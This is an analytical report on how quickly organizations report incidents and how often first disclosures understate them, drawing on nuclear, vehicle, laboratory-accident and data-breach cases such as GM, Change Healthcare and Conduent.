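- An operator has one hour after declaring an emergency, or after departing from the plant's safety limits to deal with one.
- It has four hours after an automatic shutdown of a running reactor, or after any event related to public health and safety for which it plans a news release.
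- It has eight hours after, for example, finding a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working.

For most of these events, the deadline runs from when the event occurs. The operator does not need to know the cause or judge how the public would see it before reporting, because the event is on the list. It must then keep the NRC informed while the event continues, including about plant behavior it does not understand. A written report is due within 60 days. The NRC says it wants immediate reports in case it has to act to protect the public, and so that it has accurate information when public concern is high.

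No one seems to have published the share of notifications that arrive on time. It would be easy to compute, because the NRC posts the notifications on its website, usually within a few days, and each one gives the times of the event and the call. Operators can retract a notification if the event turns out not to qualify, so they risk little by calling early.

Short reporting deadlines do not help with a fault that nobody has noticed. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had been going on for years. The operator later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

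These limits may also change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for licensing and overseeing reactors, including existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Forecasters should check whether the final version alters the notification rule.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Carmakers have five working days to notify the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. The deadline normally runs from the company's own conclusion, as it does under the SEC's rule on material breaches.

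General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position if a knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. The engine then cut out, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but treated this as a customer convenience issue and sent dealers a bulletin. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, which made it harder for investigators to see why older cars behaved differently. GM first notified NHTSA of the defect on 7 February 2014.

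| Starting point | Lag to 7 February 2014 |
|---|---|
| An early fatal crash in a Cobalt (July 2005) | About 8½ years |
| GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags (spring 2012) | About 20 months |
| A GM committee ordered the recall (31 January 2014) | Five working days |

GM reported on time if the deadline is counted from the committee's decision. NHTSA did not accept that date, because a carmaker can't postpone its duty to report by putting off the decision. In 2014 GM paid a $35 million penalty, the most the law then allowed. The 20-month figure comes from GM's admissions in a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, under which it paid $900 million. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but the compensation fund it set up eventually accepted 124 death claims.

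Outsiders could have found the defect in GM's ignition switch much earlier. A Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch with the failed airbags in a 2007 crash report, and NHTSA twice considered a formal investigation but decided against it. In 2013, an expert working on a lawsuit for a dead driver's family discovered the part change by comparing old and new switches.

GM is an extreme case, so its delay is a poor guide to how long a typical carmaker takes. There appears to be no published figure for the typical delay, but a researcher could estimate it from the defect notices that NHTSA publishes, many of which must include a chronology. The estimate would be only as reliable as the companies' chronologies.

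### Crashes of automated vehicles

Crash reports under NHTSA's standing general order have a clearer starting point, which is when the company receives notice of the crash. The agency issued the order in June 2021 to named makers and operators of automated vehicles, and it also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. The third amendment, in effect since June 2025, gives companies five days from notice to report a serious crash. These include crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

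The earlier versions set a shorter limit for the first report, one day, and required an update after ten. NHTSA has not published an on-time rate under either limit, and outsiders cannot easily calculate one because the public data files give only the month of each crash.

The best evidence of late reporting is an audit of Tesla that NHTSA opened in August 2025. The agency said that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. The batch resembles the device makers' backlogs. NHTSA did not say what share of Tesla's reports were late.

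A prompt report can still be misleading. In October 2023 a vehicle operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, so a database that records only reporting lags would count the report as prompt. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine.

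### What goes with fast reporting

| System | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Measured timeliness | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The manufacturer hears of the event | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | 84% on time where dates are usable | Public database, with some events only in summary reports |
| Nuclear reactors | The event, or the operator's declaration of an emergency | One, four or eight hours | No published rate | NRC posts notifications |
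| Vehicle defects | The carmaker determines that there is a safety defect | Five working days | No published rate; GM took about 20 months after staff knew | NHTSA posts defect notices |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | The company receives notice of the crash | Five days if serious, otherwise monthly | No published rate; NHTSA says many Tesla reports were months late | NHTSA posts data files, with some details withheld |

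Four systems are too few to separate the effects of individual features, especially since only one system has a measured on-time rate. The evidence is still stronger for some features than for others.

The evidence best supports an early trigger for reporting. Reactor operators and automated-vehicle companies must report that something happened, while a carmaker has to report a suspected defect only after concluding that it is one. GM's engineers and lawyers could discuss the ignition switch for years without the company formally reaching that conclusion. Tesla and the device makers show that companies can still report late under an early trigger, but an outsider can detect the delay by comparing the report with a dated event. When the trigger is a company's own conclusion, nearly every report will look on time, so an auditor should give little weight to a perfect on-time record.

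Organizations probably also report faster when outsiders can see the incident. A car crash on a public road involves witnesses and often the police, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at each nuclear plant. If a pump fails in the same way at 50 hospitals, perhaps nobody outside the company will notice the pattern. But people can see an accident without knowing its cause. Police attended the Cobalt crashes, yet the defect took years to become public. The explosions at Fukushima and on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig were news within hours, but the full scale of the disasters took longer to emerge. A forecast therefore depends on whether the question concerns the accident or its cause, since news of an accident may take a day and the cause may take years.

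Automatic publication shortens the lag between the regulator report and public disclosure, because the regulator doesn't have to decide whether to release each report. It is less clear whether it makes companies report sooner, since at least 600,000 reports reached MAUDE late even though MAUDE is public. Everhart and colleagues propose that the FDA or an independent group regularly publish the names of manufacturers with many late reports, which might work better because it would make lateness embarrassing. Publishing reports might also discourage companies from filing them if they fear lawsuits or bad press, but that effect wasn't measured in any of the four cases.

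The evidence is weakest on reporting to a recipient that does not punish, because every regulator here can impose penalties. The nearest US example is in aviation, where pilots send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty for it, which gives pilots a reason to report promptly. Leniency toward late reports, by contrast, seems to do harm. Everhart and colleagues warn that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate lateness. The many late breach reports in the UK, where lateness alone drew no fines, are consistent with this. It is probably sensible to treat companies mildly when they report an incident promptly and penalize those that hold it back, but the cases here don't test that combination.

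## How long laboratories take to report research accidents

When a laboratory worker in Canada may have come into contact with a dangerous microbe, the laboratory typically tells the national regulator within a week. The public learns of the incident about a year later, in an anonymous total. Canada also protects people who report and penalizes laboratories that don't, two policies that could not be tested together in the industrial cases.

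### Canada's reporting system

Since December 2015, Canadian law has required anyone licensed to handle human pathogens or toxins to report laboratory incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. The agency collects the reports in a system called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada (LINC). Universities, hospitals, companies and government laboratories hold a little over 1,000 licences. The duty covers microbes in risk groups 2 to 4, on a scale where group 1 poses little or no danger and group 4 includes the Ebola virus. It does not cover unprocessed patient samples, so the figures may omit accidents such as a technician pricking a finger while handling a patient's blood.

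The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Notification and Reporting Under the HPTA and HPTR Using the Reporting Module* (2017) defines an exposure as contact with, or close proximity to, infectious material or toxins that may lead to illness. The person may have inhaled, swallowed, injected or absorbed the material. Nobody has to fall ill, and the laboratory needs only a reason to believe that the material may have entered the body.

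The laboratory must then notify the agency "without delay", which the agency takes to mean as soon as reasonably possible. A follow-up report on the investigation is due within 30 days, or 15 if the microbe could be used as a weapon, even if the investigation is unfinished. Workers must themselves tell the licence holder and the biological safety officer, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Notifications*. The delay before the regulator is notified therefore includes the time a worker takes to report the accident.

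Prosecutors may not use a mandatory report against the person who made it, with one exception. Failing to report is an offence, and the Public Health Agency of Canada can respond with notices of non-compliance, more frequent inspections or changes to the licence.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) measures the time from incident to report. Laboratories submitted 66 exposure reports for 2022. The agency confirmed 40 and ruled out the rest after follow-up. The median lag for the confirmed incidents was 5.5 days, and 25 of the 40 reports (62.5%) arrived within a week. The median was six days in both 2020 and 2021.

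The later annual reports *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) give similar medians. The last column below is calculated from the publication dates.

| Year | Exposure reports | Confirmed | Median days from incident to regulator report | Annual report published | Months from an incident that year to publication |
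|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 66 | 40 | 5.5 (later restated as 6) | 1 September 2023 | 8 to 20 |
| 2023 | 93 | 63 | 6 | 2 January 2025 | 12 to 24 |
| 2024 | 102 | 71 | 5 | 12 December 2025 | 11 to 23 |

#### The slow reports

The slowest reports took longer in 2023 than in 2022, which the median does not show. In 2023, a quarter of the lags were 16.25 days or longer, more than double the cutoff for the slowest quarter in 2022. Nafees and colleagues attribute the increase to an on-site inspection that found unreported exposure incidents from 2016 to 2023. A 2016 accident found this way would have reached the public totals more than eight years late.

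The figures for the slowest reports therefore depend on how hard inspectors look and how analysts select the data. Abalos and colleagues selected incidents that happened in 2022, so an old accident discovered that year would not have counted. Nafees and colleagues selected incidents reported in 2023, so their data included the backlog. Tran and colleagues extracted the 2024 data on 10 January 2025, so some slow reports of December incidents may be missing. This is right truncation again, though it probably has little effect on the median of five days.

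All three teams warn that laboratories may not report every incident, and none can say how many are missing.

#### Why the lags are short

Laboratories took five or six days from the start of an accident to report it, while companies in California took a median of 102 days from the start of a data breach. Much of the difference is probably because laboratory accidents are easier to notice. A worker who cuts a finger on a contaminated needle knows at once, but a company may not notice an intruder who is trying to stay hidden in its network.

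Some laboratory exposures go unnoticed until the worker falls ill. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes the nine confirmed infections that LINC recorded in that period. Staff recognized only four of the nine exposures when they happened. In the other five cases, investigators worked backwards from the date of illness to the exposure. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the accidents with the worst results can be among the slowest to be discovered.

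The early trigger should also help, because a laboratory can report before it knows whether anyone is infected. Protecting those who report and penalizing those who don't may help too. The Canadian record is consistent with the policy working, but it doesn't show how much of the speed is due to the policy, because there are no figures from before 2015 for comparison and unreported incidents could change the results.

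### What the public can learn

LINC's annual reports describe the microbes, types of laboratory and causes involved in accidents, but do not name the laboratories. In 2022, for example, 47 people inhaled *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness, in a single accident. Readers could learn about the accident starting in September 2023, but not where it happened.

Such a case would be hard to record in a database of public disclosures. Anyone can read about the incident, but nobody outside could match it to a laboratory or check whether that laboratory reported on time. The public loses that check, but anonymity may lead laboratories to report to the regulator sooner, since they do not risk bad publicity by reporting. None of the Canadian data tests whether it does.

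Most of these incidents would not interest a newspaper. Of the 1,058 people affected by laboratory exposures in Canada from 2016 to 2024, 96.6% did not develop an infection (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*).

The US has a narrower system for select agents, which are microbes and toxins that pose a severe threat to health. From 2004 to 2010, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received 639 reports of possible releases, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of these involved infections. The government's reports to Congress on the program give few details of each event and often omit the laboratory's name.

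### Catalogues built from public sources

Researchers studying particular accidents have to assemble lists from journals, newspapers and records requests. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events worldwide involving microbes that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They include a few deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The sources were an environmental impact statement for a US government laboratory, the reports to Congress, university records obtained by an activist group called the Sunshine Project, and individual articles.

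Manheim and Lewis call the result a lower bound on the rate of incidents in the US, and say it probably understates the rate even more elsewhere. Accidents can go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funding, and governments fear embarrassment. The press mostly covers accidents that involve a death or apparent negligence.

Their comparisons between sources support the warning. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 events. The reports to Congress omitted many accidents that the Sunshine Project had uncovered, and several that were already public. The number of known accidents rises after 2003, which may partly reflect the Sunshine Project's requests, since they began then. Some of the rise may also be real, because research on dangerous microbes expanded after the anthrax letters of 2001.

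Infections are easier to count than near misses, but lists of infections are incomplete too. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infected people in 94 public reports and counted 16 escapes of microbes separately. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) wrongly gives 309 as the number of incidents, including escapes. The number of incidents is much smaller, because one *Salmonella* outbreak among students and laboratory staff in 38 US states accounts for 109 of the infected people.

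*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues in the same research group, counts 712 infections from 2000 to 2024, about 400 more than the earlier review. The earlier review averaged about 14 infections a year, so the three added years can plausibly explain only a small part of the increase. The rest must come from a wider search, different criteria or cases published late.

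Canadian data allow a rough check of how many infections such reviews miss. Blacksell and colleagues list three Canadian infections for 2000 to 2021, while LINC recorded nine between 2016 and 2021 alone. Even if all three were among those nine, the review would have captured only a third of the infections the regulator knew about in that shorter period.

The American microbiologist Robert Pike found a higher share in the 1970s. Of the 3,921 laboratory infections he knew of, 64% had appeared in print, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018). Many of the unpublished cases came from questionnaires that Pike and a colleague, Edward Sulkin, had sent to about 5,000 laboratories. The 64% is probably too high for all infections, because Pike could not count the ones that laboratories had kept to themselves or never noticed.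 The figure is also old, and it doesn't cover exposures without illness, which journals have less reason to publish.

Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found only 27 published reports of laboratory infections in the Asia-Pacific region between 1982 and 2016, 21 of them from high-income countries and territories. This pattern more likely reflects differences in reporting than in accident rates.

### Accidents that came out late

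In April 1979, a secret military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. Workers had removed a filter for cleaning, and the plant ran without it after a miscommunication. Manheim and Lewis give a death toll of more than 100, though other counts are lower. The plant's work broke an international treaty, so there was no outside regulator to tell. The US government raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Public disclosure of the outbreak took 11 months, and official admission of its cause took 13 years.

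Three people died of infections from biological weapons research at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in the 1950s and 1960s. The US Army disclosed the deaths only under pressure from Congress, towards the end of the Vietnam War. A much later review of medical records found 423 infections in the US biological weapons program between 1943 and 1969.

In the best-documented university case, a Texas A&M researcher caught brucellosis in February 2006 after cleaning a chamber for exposing animals to airborne microbes. Doctors diagnosed the infection that April. US rules required the university to tell the CDC, but it did not do so until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, an outside group, had pressed it for records. The group made the case public the same month. The report to the CDC and the public disclosure both came about 14 months after the accident, because the same group forced both. The university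 later paid a $1 million penalty.

A 2014 accident at the CDC itself had a shorter lag, most of it inside the agency:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Staff contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the deadly H5N1 strain |
| March 2014 | The CDC sent the sample to an Agriculture Department laboratory |
| May 2014 | The receiving laboratory told the CDC's influenza laboratory about the contamination |
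| Early July 2014 | The CDC's leaders learned of it |
| 11 July 2014 | The CDC disclosed it to the public |

The accident became public about six months after it happened and seven weeks after it was discovered, but only days after the agency's leaders learned of it. An auditor who used the date the leaders learned as the discovery date would miss nearly all of the delay.

That same month, the government announced that staff had found old vials, some containing smallpox virus, in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health about a week earlier. The labels dated from 1946 to 1964. This is one of the fastest disclosures here when measured from discovery, though it might be one of the slowest if measured from when someone first mislaid the vials.

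### Choosing a base rate

Famous cases of laboratories reporting accidents months or decades late are a poor guide to the typical lag, because the delay is often why a case is famous. Journalists have little to write about when a laboratory reports a needle injury within three days. The Texas A&M infection would probably have remained a line in a government table if the university had reported it in 2006.

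Regulator data does not measure how long the public waits to learn about an accident. LINC's median of five or six days is the lag until the regulator receives a report. The public waited at least eight months for the annual totals. Nobody has published a median for the wait until an outsider can identify the laboratory, and many incidents would have no such date.

Regulators' records and news reports can give very different reporting delays. Suppose 100 accidents happen in a year. Laboratories report 90 to the regulator within a week and conceal the other ten. Four years later, journalists expose three of those ten.

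| Source | Accidents it contains | Lag it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper archive | 3 | Four years |
| Regulator's data | 90 | Under a week |
| All accidents, to the regulator | 100 | Median under a week |
| All accidents, to the public by name | 100 | No median, because 97 never become public |

The newspaper archive greatly overstates how long laboratories take to report accidents to the regulator, and it wrongly suggests that the public eventually finds out about them. The regulator's data gives the right median for reports to the regulator, but it omits the ten concealed accidents and doesn't show whether or when the public found out.

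The Canadian figures are the best available for estimating whether a regulator has heard of a known type of laboratory accident. About half of the reports arrive within five or six days, and about three quarters within roughly one to two weeks, depending on the year. These figures cover only accidents that laboratories eventually report, in one country with a broad legal duty to report and regular inspections. A reasonable range for how long an accident takes to appear in an annual total is 8 to 24 months.

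There is no comparable distribution for the public disclosure of a named laboratory's accident. For infections, Pike's 64% is a generous upper limit on the share disclosed, and the Canadian comparison suggests a third or less. The share for exposures without illness is probably far lower. The estimate should rise if someone outside the laboratory has both evidence and a reason to use it. In the cases above, that outsider was a foreign government, a legislative committee, an activist group with a right to request records, or a laboratory that received the wrong sample.

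## How often the first disclosure understates the scope

Nobody appears to have measured across industries how often first disclosures understate an incident's scope. The closest evidence comes from two US registers. About one in ten reports of large healthcare breaches contains a placeholder instead of a real count. Of the first 26 companies to report a cyber incident to the SEC as material, 13 later amended the filing, but only two used an amendment to add a material impact.

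The first figures disclosed in some well-known incidents were too low by a factor of 100 or more. These cases can't be used to estimate a base rate because, like famous laboratory accidents, they aren't a representative sample.

### Measuring the revision ratio

The revision ratio is the latest confirmed size of an incident divided by the size given in its first disclosure. If a company first reports 10,000 people affected and later confirms 15,000, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the first figure was too high.

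To learn how often first figures are too low, a researcher would record the first figure for every incident first filed in some period, such as the first quarter of 2024, then look up the same incidents one year and two years after filing. The sample has to include incidents whose figures stayed the same or fell. Every incident needs the same length of follow-up, because a company that filed last month has had little time to correct anything.

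Suppose companies file 100 reports in a quarter. Two years later, 70 figures are unchanged, 20 are higher and 10 are lower, so 20% of the first figures were too low. Journalists have written about 12 of the increases and one of the decreases. A researcher who relied on news coverage would find that the first figure was too low in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%.

Lists of the largest breaches have a similar bias. They rank breaches by the latest count, so they include a breach revised from 500 people to several million but omit one revised from several million to 500.

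The median ratio and the shares of figures that rose and fell are more useful than the mean. The ratio for Change Healthcare, the claims processor, is about 385,400 in the health department's register. If the other 741 large healthcare breaches reported in 2024 all had a ratio of 1, the mean would still be 520.

Existing databases are not built for this kind of study. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse uses the largest count in any filing about a breach, according to its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), so its totals can rise after a correction but can't fall. Many breaches also have no usable first figure. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) extracted 38,424 breaches from the same database for 2008 to 2021, and 15,732 (41%) listed zero records exposed. A ratio with zero as the first figure is undefined, so a study would have to report these cases separately.

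### The health department's register

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a register of every healthcare breach that affects 500 or more people. When an organization corrects its count, HHS amends the entry, so a researcher needs dated copies of the register to see the earlier figure.

Published research tends to use a single copy of the data. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* used data up to October 2024, before the last corrections for Change Healthcare. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* used data up to December 2025. No published study seems to compare dated copies entry by entry.

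The HIPAA Journal's monthly reports come closest, because they preserve the totals the register showed at the time. The first row below comes from The HIPAA Journal's *July 2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2025). The first total for 2025 comes from its *December 2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report*, and the later one from Compliancy Group's *Healthcare data breach statistics*, a vendor's page that draws on The HIPAA Journal.

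| Reports filed in | Total when first compiled | Later total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 43 breaches, 1.2 million people | 49 breaches, about 200 million people |
| All of 2025 | 697 breaches, 61.0 million people | 772 breaches, about 138.5 million people |

Change Healthcare accounts for 192.7 million of the people in the later figure for July 2024. Without it, about 7 million remain, still roughly six times the first total. The 2025 total grew by a factor of 2.3, probably mostly because Conduent, a contractor, raised its count from about 42,000 people to 62.2 million. Excluding Conduent from both totals lowers the factor to about 1.25.

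These are ratios of totals, so they don't show what share of breaches grew. Some of the growth also comes from breaches that HHS posted after The HIPAA Journal's first count, rather than from revisions.

Totals can also differ because they cover different sets of breaches. For 2024, HIPAA Guide's *Biggest Healthcare Data Breaches in H1 2025* (2025) gives 281.6 million people affected, while HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives 242.9 million. HHS counts only breaches that occurred in 2024, regardless of when they were reported, so the 39 million gap reflects a difference in coverage rather than a correction.

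#### Placeholders

HHS asks organizations that are unsure how many people were affected to give an estimate, which they can correct later in an addendum, but many enter a placeholder of 500 or 501 instead. Vanwyk of Bluesight, which tracks health data breaches, found in *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"* (2024) that 49 of that year's 488 reports (10%) still gave 500 on 12 September. The HIPAA Journal found placeholders in 5 of 48 reports for July 2025 and 6 of 41 for December 2025. The share that began as placeholders may be higher, since some organizations had probably replaced theirs before these counts.

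Many organizations leave the placeholder unchanged for months or years. At the end of 2023, 53 of that year's reports still had it, and 38 of them had not changed by September 2024. Another 36 reports from 2019 to 2022 still listed 500 people. A few of these reports may be accurate, but Vanwyk suspects that the ransomware cases among them each affected more than 500. DataBreaches.net, a news site, asked HHS how it follows up on placeholders but had not received a substantive answer.

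It would be better to treat 500 and 501 as missing figures, because a study that takes them at face value would give each of these reports a revision ratio of 1 and count it as accurate.

Change Healthcare is the most extreme case. It first reported to HHS five months after the attack of February 2024. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* gives the dates of its figures:

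| Date | What Change Healthcare told HHS |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | 500 people affected |
| 22 October 2024 | About 100 million notices sent |
| 24 January 2025 | About 190 million people affected, 130 million notices sent |
| 31 July 2025 | About 192.7 million people affected |

The count went from the placeholder to its latest value in just over a year, although the company's final notice didn't come until October 2025. While the register still showed 500, the public estimate was already about a third of Americans, so a forecaster using that estimate would have been much closer to the latest count than one using the register. The figure rose by only 1.4% after January 2025.

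### Amended SEC filings

When a company amends an SEC filing, both the original and the correction stay on record. A company whose first filing lacks required information must amend it within four business days of having that information. *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the rule's first year, found that 13 of the 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05, the item for material incidents, had amended their filings. With so few companies, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Companies that filed at the end of 2024 also had only a few weeks to amend before the count.

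An amendment often adds detail without making the incident look worse. Six companies described the stolen or targeted data in their first filing, and nine did so only in an amendment. Seven reported a material impact at first, and two more did so later. One company first blamed a foreign state and later a criminal group. When the clothing company V.F. Corporation amended its filing at the SEC's request, it described the scope more fully but reported no additional material impact.

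*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that no company had used an amendment to confirm a material impact. Debevoise describes one that did, so Greenberg Traurig probably missed it or classified it differently. Even by Debevoise's count, only two of the 19 companies that could have made such an upgrade did so. Greenberg Traurig also found that companies don't give the date they learned the new information, so outsiders can't check whether an amendment was on time.

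A larger study would have to look beyond filings under Item 1.05. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified the text of filings and found 309 about cyber incidents, only 48 of them under Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies disclosed about two thirds of the incidents under other items. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, gives the example of the medical technology company Stryker, which disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 on 11 March 2026, gave an update under Item 7.01 the next day, and never filed under Item 1.05. The guide also notes that River Financial filed three amendments in the five weeks after its report of 25 June 2026, so a study would have to count incidents rather than amendments to avoid inflating the total.

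The pool of filings is still small. edgar.tools, a site that analyzes SEC filings, covers 71 filings under Item 1.05 up to mid-2026.

### Why first figures come out low

#### Counts of one state's residents

A state that receives a breach report may ask only how many of its own residents were affected. Avanzi and colleagues show that in June 2023, Delaware, Hawaii, Maryland and Massachusetts published only that number. Indiana and Maine also published a total for the whole breach, and California published no count.

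Conduent, which processes documents and payments for companies and government agencies, filed in many places about one breach. Intruders were in its network from 21 October 2024 to 13 January 2025. Its filing with the Maine Attorney General reports 374 Maine residents and leaves the total blank. Other figures were much larger:

| Figure | People affected |
|---|---|
| First report to HHS | 42,616 |
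| Company's initial estimate, late October 2025 | About 4 million |
| Last state filing of 2025 | More than 10.7 million |
| Wisconsin's listing, February 2026 | More than 25 million |
| Updated report to HHS, 2026 | 62,224,658 |

TechRadar's *Conduent data breach might have been much worse than initially expected* reported the initial estimate, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse is the source for the last filing of 2025. Tom's Guide's *Conduent data breach gets bigger* reported the Wisconsin figure, and HIPAA Guide's *Conduent Business Services Confirms 2024 Data Breach Affected 62.2 Million Individuals* reported the last figure.

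Conduent's revision ratio is about 1,460 measured from its first report to HHS, about 16 from the company's initial estimate and about 6 from the last filing of 2025. The HHS register still showed 42,616 people after Texas alone had reported nearly 14.8 million, according to teiss' *Conduent data breach impact expands*. HHS counts only people whose health data was exposed, while states count other personal data as well, so some gap was to be expected. The updated HHS figure shows that this difference in counting explains little of the gap.

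#### Narrow definitions of "affected"

A first figure can be accurate and still leave out most of the victims. In a filing on 1 December 2023, the genetic testing company 23andMe said that an intruder had accessed 0.1% of its accounts, or about 14,000. Each account could also display information about the user's genetic relatives, and three days later the company confirmed that the intruder had obtained data on about 6.9 million other people this way. The second figure is about 490 times the first, but the first counts only the accounts that the intruder logged into.

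After a breach in December 2024, PowerSchool, which keeps student records for schools, filed notices only for the districts whose data it stored itself. It left out districts with their own servers, saying it had no access to their data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could confirm fewer than 900,000 affected people from all public filings, most of which listed the number as unknown.

#### Investigations still running

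Okta, which manages logins for other companies, disclosed on 20 October 2023 that an intruder had entered its customer support system. On 3 November it said the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. On 29 November it said the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of that system, which covered nearly all of its customers.

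Okta's explanation for its undercount is useful to auditors. Its staff had recreated the report that the intruder downloaded, but with a filter on, so their copy was smaller than the original. They found the mistake when they compared the file's size with the size in the security logs. The number of customers known to be affected grew about a hundredfold, although for most of them the intruder took only contact details, which is less serious than what was taken from some of the first 134.

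Companies may also start notifying people before they finish counting everyone affected. Central Maine Healthcare, a hospital group, began sending letters in July 2025 and completed its analysis that November. It first reported a very small number of affected people to Maine's attorney general, and the total later reached about 145,000, according to Paubox, an email security vendor.

Japanese regulators first rated the severity of the Fukushima nuclear accident one day after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, before anyone could inspect the reactors. They rated it 4 on the international scale, which runs up to 7, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April, when they began to treat the damaged reactors as one event. Each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity, but the levels are categories, not measurements, so a ratio between the first and final ratings would be misleading.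 Estimates of the radioactive material released can be compared as a ratio, and the regulator's rose from 370,000 terabecquerels in April to 770,000 in June, a ratio of about 2.1.

#### Deliberate minimizing

An outsider can rarely tell whether a low figure was an honest mistake. The clearest evidence comes from legal cases, such as the one against the US bank Flagstar. On 25 January 2021, after a cyberattack, Flagstar told investors that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information." The SEC alleged that the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken sensitive customer data. Flagstar amended the filing on 9 February. It paid $3.5 million in a 2024 settlement without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to Debevoise.

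The Deepwater Horizon oil spill combined real uncertainty with concealment. The rig exploded on 20 April 2010. The published estimates of the leak rose over the following months:

| Date | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2010 | 1,000 |
| 28 April 2010 | 5,000 |
| 27 May 2010 | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 15 June 2010 | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August 2010 | 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000 |

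The ratio for the initial flow is 62, or about 12 if measured from the 28 April estimate. That estimate came from a government scientist, so BP, which owned the well, was not the only source of low numbers. But in November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted that it had withheld documents and given false information about the flow. The total remained in dispute, with the government estimating 4.9 million barrels and a federal judge finding in 2015 that 4.0 million had left the reservoir.

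Concealment can involve wording as well as numbers. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant, acknowledged in 2016 that its president had told staff during the accident not to use the term "core meltdown".

Such cases don't show how common minimizing is. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni studied 445 breach notices from 2014 and recommended stricter rules on their content to keep companies from playing down the risk. The recommendation is about how companies describe a breach, which matters even when they report its size correctly.

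### When the first figure is too high

Because Canadian laboratories must report suspected exposures, many of their reports turn out to be false alarms. The regulator ruled out 26 of the 66 exposures reported for 2022, or 39%. In 2023 and 2024 it did not confirm about 30%. The number of people involved in confirmed incidents changed much less. Laboratories first reported 94 people in the confirmed 2022 incidents, and Abalos and colleagues counted 93 after follow-up. Requiring laboratories to report suspected exposures therefore seems to inflate the number of incidents without causing much error in their size.

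A company can also overstate a breach by counting database entries as people. On 30 November 2018 the hotel company Marriott said that a breach of its Starwood reservation system might involve up to 500 million guests. On 4 January 2019 it lowered the upper limit to about 383 million records, and said that the number of guests was smaller because some had several records. The UK regulator later put the figure at 339 million records. The ratio of that figure to Marriott's first is about 0.68, and would be lower if the later figure counted people instead of records.

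Estimates for smaller breaches can also fall. One healthcare provider reported the theft of five desktop computers with data on more than 500 people, but an investigation found that about 260 were involved, according to a copy of the HHS register hosted on Wolfram Cloud. The provider had some reason to round up, because 500 is the threshold for prompt reporting.

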